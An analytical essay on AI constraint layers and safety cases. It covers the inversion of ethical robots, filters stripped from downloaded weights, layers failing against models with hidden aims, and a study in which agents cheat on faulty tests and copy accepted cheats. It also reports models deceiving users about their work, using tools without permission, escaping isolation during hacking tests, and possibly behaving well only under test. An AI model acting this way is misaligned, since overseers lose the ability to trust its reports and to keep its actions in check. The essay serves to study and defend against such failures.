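| Competitive | The robot's own score | Robot goes to the correct button and blocks the player | Robot goes to the correct button and ignores the player |
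| Aggressive | Minus the player's score | Robot points to the wrong button, and the player switches | Robot does nothing |

A minus sign was enough to turn the helpful robot into a harmful one, because helping and harming the player required the same predictions. Vanderelst and Winfield call this result "hardly surprising". The demonstrations were small and used a simple game, but the argument doesn't depend on the number of trials.

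In the published version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) consider who might make such a change. A manufacturer could do it secretly for profit, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on diesel emissions tests. A user or a support engineer could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Hackers could change the rules for a whole fleet of driverless cars, which Vanderelst and Winfield consider the most serious risk. They conclude that these dangers raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

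This conclusion is too broad for most constraint layers, because an attacker can do much less with a layer that can only block actions than with one that can choose them. The robot's ethical layer could choose an action and make the robot carry it out. A maximum-dose check can only hold an order. If someone reversed the check, it would let overdoses through and stop safe orders, but it couldn't order an overdose itself. Arkin's governor is closer to the dose check, although its override can turn a prohibition into a permission.

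A driverless car's base system has to detect pedestrians to avoid them, so a hacker can misuse that ability even if the car has no ethical layer. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that explicit ethical rules make an attack easier because they reduce the robot's behaviour to a few lines of code that someone can change. They did not test this by comparing attacks on robots with and without such rules.

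If a robot can't confirm its rules with a secure server, their two versions also respond differently. The robot shuts down in the 2016 version, but in the 2018 version it turns off its ethical rules and carries on. The second option may suit a household robot that is reasonably safe without those rules, but it would be a terrible fallback for an armed robot, because anyone who jammed the connection would also remove the constraint.

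### Filters stay behind when the model is downloaded

A language model's filters are even easier to remove if the user has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. When a company hosts a model, every request passes through its servers, where the filters run as separate programs. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those programs. Even a probe, which reads the numbers a model computes as it runs, is extra code that whoever runs the model can leave out. The developer can publish a guard model alongside the weights but can't make anyone use it. Refusals learned in training are stored in the weights, so they remain after a download, although further training can undo them.

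This affects the Pentagon directly. Reflection, which DW describes as a startup making powerful open-source AI, is among the companies whose technology the department is putting on its classified networks. The White House memorandum also tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and lets them customise it. If a military has the weights of a capable model that never had OpenAI's filters, it doesn't need OpenAI's permission to run the model without them. Keeping the weights secret doesn't guarantee that a developer keeps control, either. Anthropic never published Claude Gov's weights, but once the model ran on systems Anthropic couldn't access, only the contract restrained the customer.

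User control of the layer is a much smaller problem when the danger is accidental. A hospital that downloads a model to write medication orders has good reason to add a dose check, since it wants to avoid harming its patients. It may build a better check than the developer could, because it has the patients' records. But a layer the user controls doesn't protect against a user who wants the harmful output.

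### Do layers encourage riskier deployment?

A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. The same effect, called risk compensation, could occur with AI systems if a company or an army relies on a constraint layer to justify uses it would otherwise avoid. Vanderelst and Winfield ask whether ethical robots might give people "a false sense of security", but they offer no data.

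OpenAI gives a more concrete account of its own decision. It says it held off from classified work at first because its safeguards were not ready, and went ahead once it thought they were. So the layer did lead to more deployment, as filters did when Anthropic released Fable to the public. But a layer is meant to make a system safer so that it can be deployed more widely. Wider deployment becomes a problem if use grows by more than the layer reduces the risk, or if people overestimate the layer.

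Suppose a company believes that its layer misses 20% of harmful cases, and therefore uses the system four times as much as it did without the layer. If the company is right, total harm falls to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 of its earlier level. If the layer misses 50%, total harm rises to 4 × 0.5 = 2 times its earlier level, and the company would have caused less harm if it had never added the layer or increased its use.

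The Pentagon dispute is poor evidence that this happens. The department wanted unrestricted use whether or not the models had filters, and it had used Claude Gov for almost a year without a filter that could block anything. Anthropic gave up its military work instead of treating the available guardrails as good enough for autonomous weapons. OpenAI's decision fits the theory better, but the company's own account of its reasoning can't show what it would have done without a safety stack, or whether it overestimated the one it had.

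Risk compensation is hard to recognise even with good data. Lyons and colleagues found almost the same error rate for hospital infusions with and without dose-limit pumps. The nurses may have trusted the pumps too much and checked less carefully, or they may have remained careful while the pumps missed most of the errors. To know which happened, researchers would need a record of how carefully the nurses checked each infusion before and after the hospital installed the pumps. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a record of what uses an organisation allowed, and how much human review it required, before and after it added the layer.

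## Does a layer help when the model's own values are in doubt?

A layer protects less against a model with bad aims than against one that makes mistakes, because a model with bad aims may favour harmful actions that the layer lets through. A model's values, or aims, are the outcomes it tends to pursue, whether or not its makers intended them. No test can yet settle what a model's values are, so a developer usually has to decide whether to release it while some doubt remains.

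The argument for relying on a layer despite that doubt has four premises:

- Coverage: all serious harm passes through something that the layer inspects.
- Recognition: the layer recognises the harm.
- No adaptation: the model doesn't shape its behaviour to the layer's weak spots.
- Permanence: the layer stays in place and keeps working.

Real layers miss some harmful actions, and a miss rate measured in tests carries over to real use only if the model doesn't concentrate its harmful actions in the cases the layer misses. If a layer detected every harmful action, the premise about adaptation would be unnecessary.

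How well each premise holds depends on where the harm comes from:

| Premise | The model makes mistakes | A person misuses the model | The model has unintended aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Holds if the layer checks the kind of action that goes wrong | Holds if people can reach the model only through the filters | Doubtful, since harm may come through an output nobody thought to check |
| Recognition | Developers can test it on past mistakes | Red teams can test it | Hard to test, because harmful actions may look like ordinary work |
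| No adaptation | Holds, because mistakes aren't aimed at anything | Fails, because the attacker adapts | Depends on the aims that are in doubt |
| Permanence | Staff may switch off annoying alerts | Users may remove a layer they control | The model may be able to interfere with the layer |

Suppose the hospital's dosing assistant has come to favour heavy sedation. It also writes summaries for the next doctor, and the dose check doesn't inspect them. If a summary leaves out how drowsy a patient is, the doctor may order more of the drug, and the check won't hold the order if the dose is ordinary. The hospital can catch such omissions by having someone compare the summaries with the nurses' notes. Engineers can similarly improve recognition and permanence by working on the layer and its surroundings.

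Designers of a layer can do much less about the model adapting to it. Keeping details of the layer secret may make its weak spots harder to find, but whether the model favours those weak spots depends on the model. A company that adds a layer because it can't vouch for the model's values therefore still has to vouch that those values won't lead the model to favour the layer's weak spots.

People who misuse a model also adapt, but they are outside the system. The company can close their accounts, and the model's training to refuse works against their attacks. If the bad aims are the model's own, every copy has them in every conversation, which makes them a common-cause failure. A more capable release may also be better at finding weak spots in the layer.

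Permanence can also fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal hacking tests, with some safeguards reduced, the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

### How the miss rate changes the risk

Let *p* be the chance that the model has bad aims, *q* the chance that it attempts serious harm if it does, and *m* the layer's miss rate for such attempts. Then:

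risk = *p* × *q* × *m*

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance of bad aims and assumes the worst about *q*, so that a model with bad aims is certain to make an attempt. If the layer misses 1% of such attempts, the risk is:

0.02 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 0.02%.

If it misses half of them, the risk is:

0.02 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%.

The developer has the same doubts about the model in both cases, but the second risk is 50 times higher. A layer with a 50% miss rate only reduces that risk from 2% to 1%.

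A developer might take *m* from tests with outside attackers. On the latest version of Anthropic's classifiers, for example, attackers found one high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. With that figure as *m*, the risk would be about 1 in 10 million:

0.02 × 1 × (1 / 198,000) ≈ 0.0000001

This result would be meaningless for a model whose own values are in doubt, because the attackers were people trying to get answers to forbidden questions. The filters on Claude Fable 5 are also aimed at misuse. A model with bad aims might do harm through a company's accounts or a hospital's rota, which these filters don't cover. The filters could miss close to 100% of such harm, however well they had done against attackers.

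The two kinds of attempt also differ in difficulty. An outside attacker has to overcome the model's training to refuse, which doesn't hinder a model acting on its own aims. But a human attacker can study each refusal and try thousands of variations, while a model may start every conversation with no record of earlier attempts. So the rate from red teaming could be too low or too high, and the test doesn't show which.

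A developer could instead instruct a model to attempt harm and count how many attempts the layer catches. This comes closer to measuring *m*, but a model with bad aims may not try its hardest when its developer is testing what it can get past the layer. A low miss rate is therefore only weak evidence that the layer works, although a high one would still be cause for concern.

### What a clean record is worth

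A company might hope to settle its doubts by running the model behind the layer for a while. Suppose that over a three-month trial, a good model has a 99% chance of triggering no flags and a bad one has a 90% chance. If the company starts with a 2% suspicion and the trial produces no flags, the chance that the model is bad becomes:

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8%.

The trial has barely changed the estimated probability that the model is bad, because a bad model would probably have passed it too. A single clean trial would lower the estimate to 0.2% only if the layer flagged a bad model about 90% of the time instead of 10%. With the original layer, reaching 0.2% would take 25 clean trials, or more than six years, and the company would probably have replaced the model long before then.

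Even that assumes that the trials are independent. If a dosing assistant's harmful orders are all under the maximum dose, they will go unflagged in the 25th trial for the same reason as in the first. And if a bad model behaves well whenever someone is testing it, it will trigger flags in tests as rarely as a good one, so no number of clean tests would reduce the 2%.

A flag is much stronger evidence. With the same figures, one trial that produces a flag raises the suspicion to:

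(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

About five out of six flagged models would still be good, so a flag is more than enough reason to investigate a model but not enough to scrap it.

### Catching a cheat and preventing the next one

The best general reason to expect a layer to work on a very capable model is that checking work is often easier than producing it. Most people can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, even one they could never have solved. If harmful work is likewise easier to check than to produce, a modest layer can constrain a much more capable model.

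*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives some evidence for this from 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

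In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer was the same model as the agents doing the work, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Although the model often cheated as a worker, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats as a reviewer. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use one AI system to check another.

But the reviewer's verdict did not stop other agents from cheating. After each review, another agent saw the cheat in the team's shared record, nearly always labelled "rejected". Of these 172 agents, 59 (34%) cheated. It is hard to tell how many cheated because of what they saw. In another experiment, agents with an empty record cheated 44% of the time when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 6% of the time when the instructions didn't say this.

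When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When the record also showed that an audit had later reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, 68% still copied it.

This may not matter much to a company that only wants to keep bad code out of its product. If the reviewer also read the 59 new cheats and was equally accurate, it would probably reject all of them. The layer would then filter out the cheats but do little to improve the agents' behaviour, so the company would have to keep it running, with the same low miss rate, for as long as it used the agents.

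A faulty check can also make behaviour worse. In most of the experiments, software automatically accepted any code that passed the visible tests, including the cheats. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid mainly attributes this to agents treating acceptance as permission, and their written reasoning often cited acceptance as a reason to copy. Another explanation is that agents learned a method that worked from the record, which would also explain why so many copied rejected cheats.

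These results make the chance of bad aims, *p*, harder to estimate, because it may depend on the deployment as well as the model. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Under the same rule, they cheated in nearly every case once a teammate's cheat had been accepted. A developer who tested the model only on its own would have badly underestimated how often it would cheat in a team.

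Some corrections worked better than rejection. When the record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 after two warnings. But a warning was much weaker once the cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated despite it. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time. New agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, not far above the 32% for agents whose predecessors had seen an empty record.

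The experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Cheating on a test is also very different from wanting to harm anyone. The experiments are better evidence about how easily a model stops following a rule than about how a model with dangerous aims would behave.

### Quick responses and hard limits

A layer that catches an attempt gives people the chance to investigate and correct the model. How much this helps depends on how quickly they respond. If the layer misses 1% of attempts and the developer suspends a model with bad aims after its first attempt, the chance that the attempt succeeds is 1%. If the model makes 100 independent attempts before anyone reads the log, the chance that at least one succeeds with the same layer is about 63%. Since most flagged models would be good ones, a sensible response to a flag is to pause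 the model and investigate.

OpenAI's response to the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, came late. According to Fortune (2026), the company did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. It then paused new model training for two weeks, added more monitoring of its agents and isolated its testing environments more thoroughly. These corrections were substantial, but agents that can work day and night can do a lot in a week.

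A late response is also more dangerous with more capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) points out that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but argues that a more capable group of agents with no worse aims could have caused a catastrophe. On this view, the risk can grow from one release to the next even if the developer's confidence in its models' values does not fall.

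Hard limits on what a model may do avoid many of these problems because they don't depend on anyone judging the model's intentions. If a payment agent has a daily limit of £10,000, every payment counts towards the total, so the agent can't find a type of payment that escapes the limit, even if it adapts its behaviour.

The layer still needs coverage and permanence, and the company has to set one limit for all copies of the agent together. If it runs 40 agents with separate limits, it could lose £400,000 in a day, because the agents share the same aims and might well all misbehave at once.

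The main drawback is that many valuable jobs have no quantity worth limiting. If a model writes the software that a bank runs on, limiting how many lines it writes each day does almost nothing to protect the bank. The bank can stop the model from installing the software itself, but then somebody has to judge whether the code is good.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI judged the models themselves

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it hardly relied on the filters to argue that the model's own values were acceptable. It ran an automated assessment on Mythos 5 and found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, similar to that of Opus 4.8. It inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model.

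The inference is reasonable, because filters don't change the model behind them and so shouldn't change its values. But the same model can behave differently in different surroundings, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in Vaid's experiments. The general public would use Fable in a far wider range of settings than the vetted partners who had Mythos, so an assessment would be more convincing if it included some of those settings. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of other agents, since testing one agent at a time can't reveal behaviour that spreads between agents.

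OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model did badly in alignment tests, and on 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI objected to the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do.

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, gives more detail from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model had become worse than its predecessor in both respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

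OpenAI had layers it could have relied on. Its safety overview for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, describes monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. OpenAI also describes an alignment evaluation that checks the whole model, not individual outputs, and can block the model before the company's own staff use it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring as measures the company uses together.

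Constraint layers could have dealt with some of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults. If a model uses outside tools without permission, the developer can block the tools until a person approves. But this model was useful partly because it could complete difficult tasks without human help, and frequent requests for approval would have removed much of that advantage. Dishonesty is harder to contain, because users who ask what the model has done and reviewers who read its report both depend on a truthful answer. A separate log of its actions would help, but somebody would have to compare the log with the report.

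The decision leaves open whether some layer could have made GPT-6.1 Astra safe. OpenAI may also have worried about its reputation after a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving, and a model that misreports its own work is a poor product in any case. But the company gave up the planned release of a model more capable than its predecessors, so it evidently did not regard its monitoring and filters as a substitute for a model that behaves well.

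Developers can also look for evidence about a model's values in how they train it. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can help assess training processes as well as finished models. These evaluators might notice that training had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. That wouldn't prove what the model's aims are, but it would be new evidence, which another test often doesn't provide because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

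### Does safety lie in the module or the agent?

*Enforcing Machine Ethics* (Slocombe and Dennis, 2021) approaches this question through Martha Wells's science-fiction series *The Murderbot Diaries*. The narrator, who calls itself Murderbot, is a security robot that a company built partly from cloned human tissue. The company controls such robots with a "governor module" that prevents or punishes forbidden actions. Murderbot has secretly disabled its module. In the 35,000 hours or so since, it has mostly watched television serials, and it reports "still not much murdering".

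Slocombe and Dennis distinguish three stages at which a module could intervene. An AI conceives of an action as a possible solution to a problem, desires it as the preferred solution, and then performs it. The module in the stories seems to work mainly on performance. One robot wants to kill its owner, who knows this and trusts the module to prevent it. The module stops the robot from attacking her, but not from asking Murderbot for help, which could also lead to her death. The coverage premise fails here because the module blocks direct acts but leaves an indirect route open.

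Most real constraint layers also limit which actions the model performs, while training can intervene earlier by changing which actions the model considers or prefers.

Murderbot's past makes the module look even less important. It remembers killing many people at a mine and fears that it disabled its module to do so. It later discovers that malware from a rival mining operation caused the killings, and that its module was in place at the time and it had not disabled it. The company then fitted a new module, which Murderbot disabled so that nothing similar could happen again. It went on to save many people after that.

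A novelist can write any robot as kind, so the Murderbot stories can't show how often an unconstrained machine would behave well. They also include a robot that wants to kill its owner. Murderbot eventually disables that robot's module, asking only that it not hurt anyone on the space station they are visiting. Most readers would probably want the robot to keep its module.

The owner may be unable to tell a good robot from a murderous one while their modules work, because both may act alike. A layer that silently prevents harm also hides evidence about the agent. Real layers can reduce this problem by recording every action they block so that people can investigate. But an agent that never attempts anything the layer would block leaves no such record, whether it has good values or is only being careful to avoid being blocked.

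Slocombe and Dennis also compare a separate ethics module with ethical reasoning that is part of how the system thinks. If someone removes a separate module, the system keeps working, but if ethics is part of all its reasoning, removing it would leave the system unable to reason at all. A separate module is easier to check, but Slocombe and Dennis note that a simple judge relies on another part of the system to describe the situation accurately. If that part belongs to a model that is sometimes dishonest, as GPT-6.1 Astra was, the judge may apply a good rule to a false description.

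One of Vaid's comparisons comes close to testing whether safety depends on the module or the agent. Several models were given the same rule against cheating, the same faulty test and the same record showing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated more than 90% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Since the check was equally bad for both, the difference must have come from the models.

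That is a strong argument for working on the agent as well as the layer around it. It is weaker evidence that Claude models are safe in general, because Vaid tested only one of them. Vaid also cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

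## What must a safety case built on a separate layer show?

A safety case built on a separate layer must show that the harm that gets past the layer is tolerable and will stay tolerable for as long as the system is in use. Along with a low miss rate in testing, the developer has to show that the tests resemble real use, that serious harm can't bypass the layer, and that the layer will stay in place.

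### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a top claim about a particular system in a particular setting. Subclaims support the top claim, and evidence supports each subclaim. The developer also states assumptions, which the argument relies on but does not establish. A short case for the hospital's dosing assistant might look like this:

- Top claim: with the dose check in place, no more than 5 in 10,000 of the assistant's orders on adult wards will be harmful.
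  - Subclaim: the check holds every order above the maximum dose. The evidence is a pharmacist's review of the table and a proof that the software compares the numbers correctly.
  - Subclaim: no more than 5 in 10,000 orders are harmful in any other way. The evidence is a review by doctors of a large random sample of orders.
  - Assumption: the weights in patients' records are correct.

This case fails because the second subclaim is false. Although the dose check is perfect, the assistant in the earlier example ordered 10 wrong drugs in every 10,000 orders. Setting out the argument makes it obvious that the hospital needs a way to catch wrong drugs rather than a better dose check. It also shows what could invalidate the case later, such as new scales that record pounds as kilograms.

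For safeguards against misuse, AISI recommends that developers state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they consider, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. It also recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or check the developer's own. These steps do not specify how a developer gets from a finding such as "experts needed seven hours" to a decision about release.

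### From hours of red teaming to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) fill this gap with a worked template in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The safety case's top claim is that the assistant with safeguards doesn't raise the expected harm from one class of risks above a set threshold.

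The imaginary developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds input and output classifiers. It also checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains the model and classifiers every day against new ones. It then measures how much time all this costs an attacker:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
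2. A red team tries to get answers. For each member, the developer records how many requests have succeeded after each hour of work. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's).
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds this to the red team's times. The main team keeps its accounts, because constant bans would leave it little time to look for jailbreaks.
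4. The developer combines and extrapolates the results to estimate *E*(*r*), the time it takes to get *r* harmful requests past the safeguards.

The red team has to be at least as good at getting past the safeguards as the novices it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues would pay its members well for success, tell them at least as much about the safeguards as a novice could learn, and let them use jailbreaks from the internet or the black market. None of them should own shares in the company, because they would profit if the model looked safe.

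The next step is an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. It treats safeguards as a cost in time and assumes that people give up if a project takes too long. The expected harm per year is:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The developer calculates *R* for a world with the guarded assistant and for one with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

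The safeguards affect *p*(*t*). Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests to an unguarded assistant take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the novice needs *E*(*r*) longer to reach the same chance of success:

*p*guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

### A calculation with numbers

Clymer and colleagues publish curves rather than a worked result, but a simplified example with invented numbers shows how the model behaves. Say that 10 people a year start a project that would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded. Anyone who finishes has a 5% chance of success, and anyone who gives up has none. Every two months, half of those still working give up. If the project takes *m* months, the expected number of deaths per year is:

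10 × 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5^(*m*/2) = 500 × 0.5^(*m*/2)

The project takes 12 months without an assistant and 4 months with an unguarded one. The red team's results suggest that getting past the safeguards adds 6 months.

| Situation | Months needed | Share who finish | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 | 1.6% | 7.8 |
| Unguarded assistant | 4 | 25% | 125 |
| Guarded assistant | 10 | 3.1% | 15.6 |

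The guarded assistant adds 15.6 − 7.8 = 7.8 expected deaths a year, compared with about 117 for the unguarded one. If the threshold is 10, the developer can release it. But changing one input at a time gives very different results:

| Change | Deaths the guarded assistant adds per year |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8 |
| Twice as many attempts, or twice as many deaths per success | 15.6 |
| People are twice as patient (half give up every four months) | 25.9 |
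| Evasion takes half as long (three months) | 36.4 |
| Evasion takes no time, because someone has published a universal jailbreak | 117 |

The result depends most on the time needed to evade the safeguards, which is also the input that can change overnight. A developer who overestimates this time by a factor of two underestimates the added deaths by a factor of almost five.

Doubling the inputs about people has a smaller effect, but those inputs may be wrong by much more than a factor of two. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic by multiplying six quantities, including how many people have the skills and how many of those would try. The annual chance was 0.15% without advanced AI help and 1.05% with it, before any safeguards. Expected deaths rose from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. But the 90%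 range for the chance with AI help ran from 0.15% to 12.75%, so the top was 85 times the bottom.

In Righetti's view, the evidence on how many people would make an attempt is among the weakest in the model. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the estimates. Their typical answers were broadly similar to Righetti's, although some individuals' ranges did not overlap.

Righetti's results also cast doubt on one of Clymer and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, that the number of attempts stays fixed. If AI makes an attack easier, more people may try. In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' success rate in the laboratory to 10% alone kept expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising the share of them who try to one in a million alone kept expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both led to more than 100,000. A developer who assumes a fixed number of attempts could therefore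 badly underestimate the harm from a weak filter.

The uncertainty is too large for a developer to know whether its assistant adds 7.8 deaths a year or 20. The model is more useful for comparing safeguards and for finding out which assumptions would have to be wrong for a release to be a mistake. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

### Keeping the estimate current after release

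A risk estimate made before release goes out of date as more people attack the system and share what works. The imaginary developer therefore releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and keeps the red team working after release. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer acts within a month, either by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access.

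Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is fast enough by simulating a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, novices still needed a long time to finish their projects, so the risk took three months to cross the threshold, which would have left the developer two months to spare.

This margin exists only for slow harms. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when someone can do serious damage within days or with a few requests, and leave such cases an open problem. Hacking is often such a case, because an attacker can use a working exploit the day the model writes it. The template therefore suits biological weapons risks better than the cybersecurity risks that were the main concern when Fable 5 was released.

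### Eight things the developer has to establish

The same questions arise for most constraint layers, whether they guard a chatbot, a drug pump or a weapon. The evidence that developers offer is often weaker than the evidence that would settle the question:

| What must be true | Evidence that would count | What developers often offer |
|---|---|---|
| The case covers every serious hazard | A systematic search for ways the system could do harm, which outsiders have tried to extend | A list of forbidden topics |
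| The layer can see the facts it needs | Tests on pairs of cases that differ only in the fact that matters, such as where the data came from | Accuracy on cases where the wording reveals the harm |
| The miss rate is low under adaptive attack | Weeks of attack on the version for release, by well-paid experts who know how it works | Old jailbreaks, or a short contest on a similar system |
| The layer doesn't fail together with the base system | The miss rate on cases where the base system actually fails | Two separate failure rates, multiplied |
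| The fallback is safe | Tests that interrupt the system at every stage of its work, and a count of harm from false positives | The share of requests the layer refuses |
| Nobody can remove or weaken the layer | Attempts by staff, customers and the base system itself to switch it off | A contract or a promise |
| Repairs come faster than exploitation | Timed drills, and an estimate of how soon harm would follow a jailbreak | A reward for reporting jailbreaks |
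| The remaining harm is tolerable | An estimate with its range of uncertainty, and a limit set before the tests | A statement that the benefits outweigh the risks |

A weakness in any row can make the safety case fail. If a developer is 95% confident of each of the eight claims, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

Some of the better evidence is fairly easy to gather. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends running the same tests with a control switched on and off, then dividing the highest plausible harm with it by the lowest plausible harm without it. Suppose between 80 and 90 of 100 attacks succeed without a filter, and between 1 and 4 succeed with it. The filter then lets through at most 4/80, or 5%, of the harm. This comparison prevents a developer from crediting the filter with refusals that came from the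 model's own training.

*R-BED* also gives a cautious rule for developers who have no evidence that two safeguards fail independently. If one fails in 10% of cases and the other in 20%, both could fail together in 0% to 10% of cases. The developer should assume 10%, rather than the 2% obtained by multiplying the two rates.

Evidence that is good enough for one customer may be worthless for another. Clymer and colleagues argue that a hypothetical developer's safeguards will stay in place partly because no outsider seems both willing and able to remove them. This argument is reasonable for a public chatbot running on the developer's own servers, but not for a contract like Google's with the Pentagon, under which the government can have the filters adjusted.

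Customers also depend on developers for much of the evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through the case of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write safety-critical code. The company would benefit from a safety case for the model that it could include in its own, but the developers of the most capable models don't currently supply one. Similarly, a hospital that rents a language model can test its dose check thoroughly, but it has to rely on the developer's account of how the model was trained.

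### What clean tests can show

Suppose that a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases. The chance that it passes *n* independent random trials without a failure is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *n* trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is the rate that would give a 5% chance of such a clean result. For large *n*, this limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *R-BED* calculates that 29 clean trials show a failure rate below 10%, 299 show a rate below 1%, and 2,995 show a rate below 0.1%.

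To show that fewer than 5 in 10,000 of the assistant's orders are harmful, the hospital would need about 6,000 orders in a row without a harmful one. If it found a single harmful order, it would need about 9,500 in total. Small tests easily miss rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 requests, a test of 300 random requests will find no harmful answers 74% of the time.

More trials would solve that problem, but *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes gaps in the evidence that more data can close from gaps it can't. The 3/*n* rule works only if the trials are a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use. Medication orders roughly meet this condition, because next month's patients will resemble this month's, but attacks don't. Suppose a filter fails on only 1 in 100,000 of the requests people might send. An attacker who finds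 a request the filter misses can send it every time, so the miss rate for that attacker is 100%.

Red teaming deals with this partly by letting testers choose their attacks, but it doesn't provide a 3/*n* guarantee either. According to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, the results can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use.

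An opponent can also wait until the tests are over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who lets a system behave normally until it has permanent approval and then interferes with it. Let *n* be the total number of trials, *S* the trial at which approval comes, and *v* the chance of a harmful event in each trial once the attacker is active. The expected number of harmful events is:

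*v* × (*n* − *S*)

For example, 3,000 clean trials suggest a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, or at most about 7 harmful events in the next 7,000 trials. If *v* is 1%, the attacker causes 70. A cleverer test doesn't help, even if the evaluator adapts it during the test or keeps its random choices secret, because there is nothing to detect until the test has ended. In Singh's simulation of robots working together, commands broke the robots' separation rule in 34 of 36 episodes after approval.

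The remedy is for the operator to monitor the system continuously and be able to withdraw approval permanently. Singh shows that the harm above a chosen reference rate then grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so a system that runs 100 times as long would cause only about 10 times as much excess harm. This still allows some harm before the monitor reacts, which may be unacceptable if a single event could kill thousands.

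These limits are a good reason to measure the effort an attack takes, as Clymer and colleagues do, instead of quoting a failure rate. The next attacker may be quicker than the red team, but attackers still have to spend time, and the developer can keep measuring how much after release.

### What safety engineers object to

Safety engineers have complained that AI researchers borrow the name of the safety case without much of the practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes the most detailed version of this criticism. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. They test jet engines against bird strikes, for example, but they consider an engine safe mainly because of careful decisions throughout its design. Most of the AI safety cases reviewed in the paper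 concentrate instead on the decision to release a finished model.

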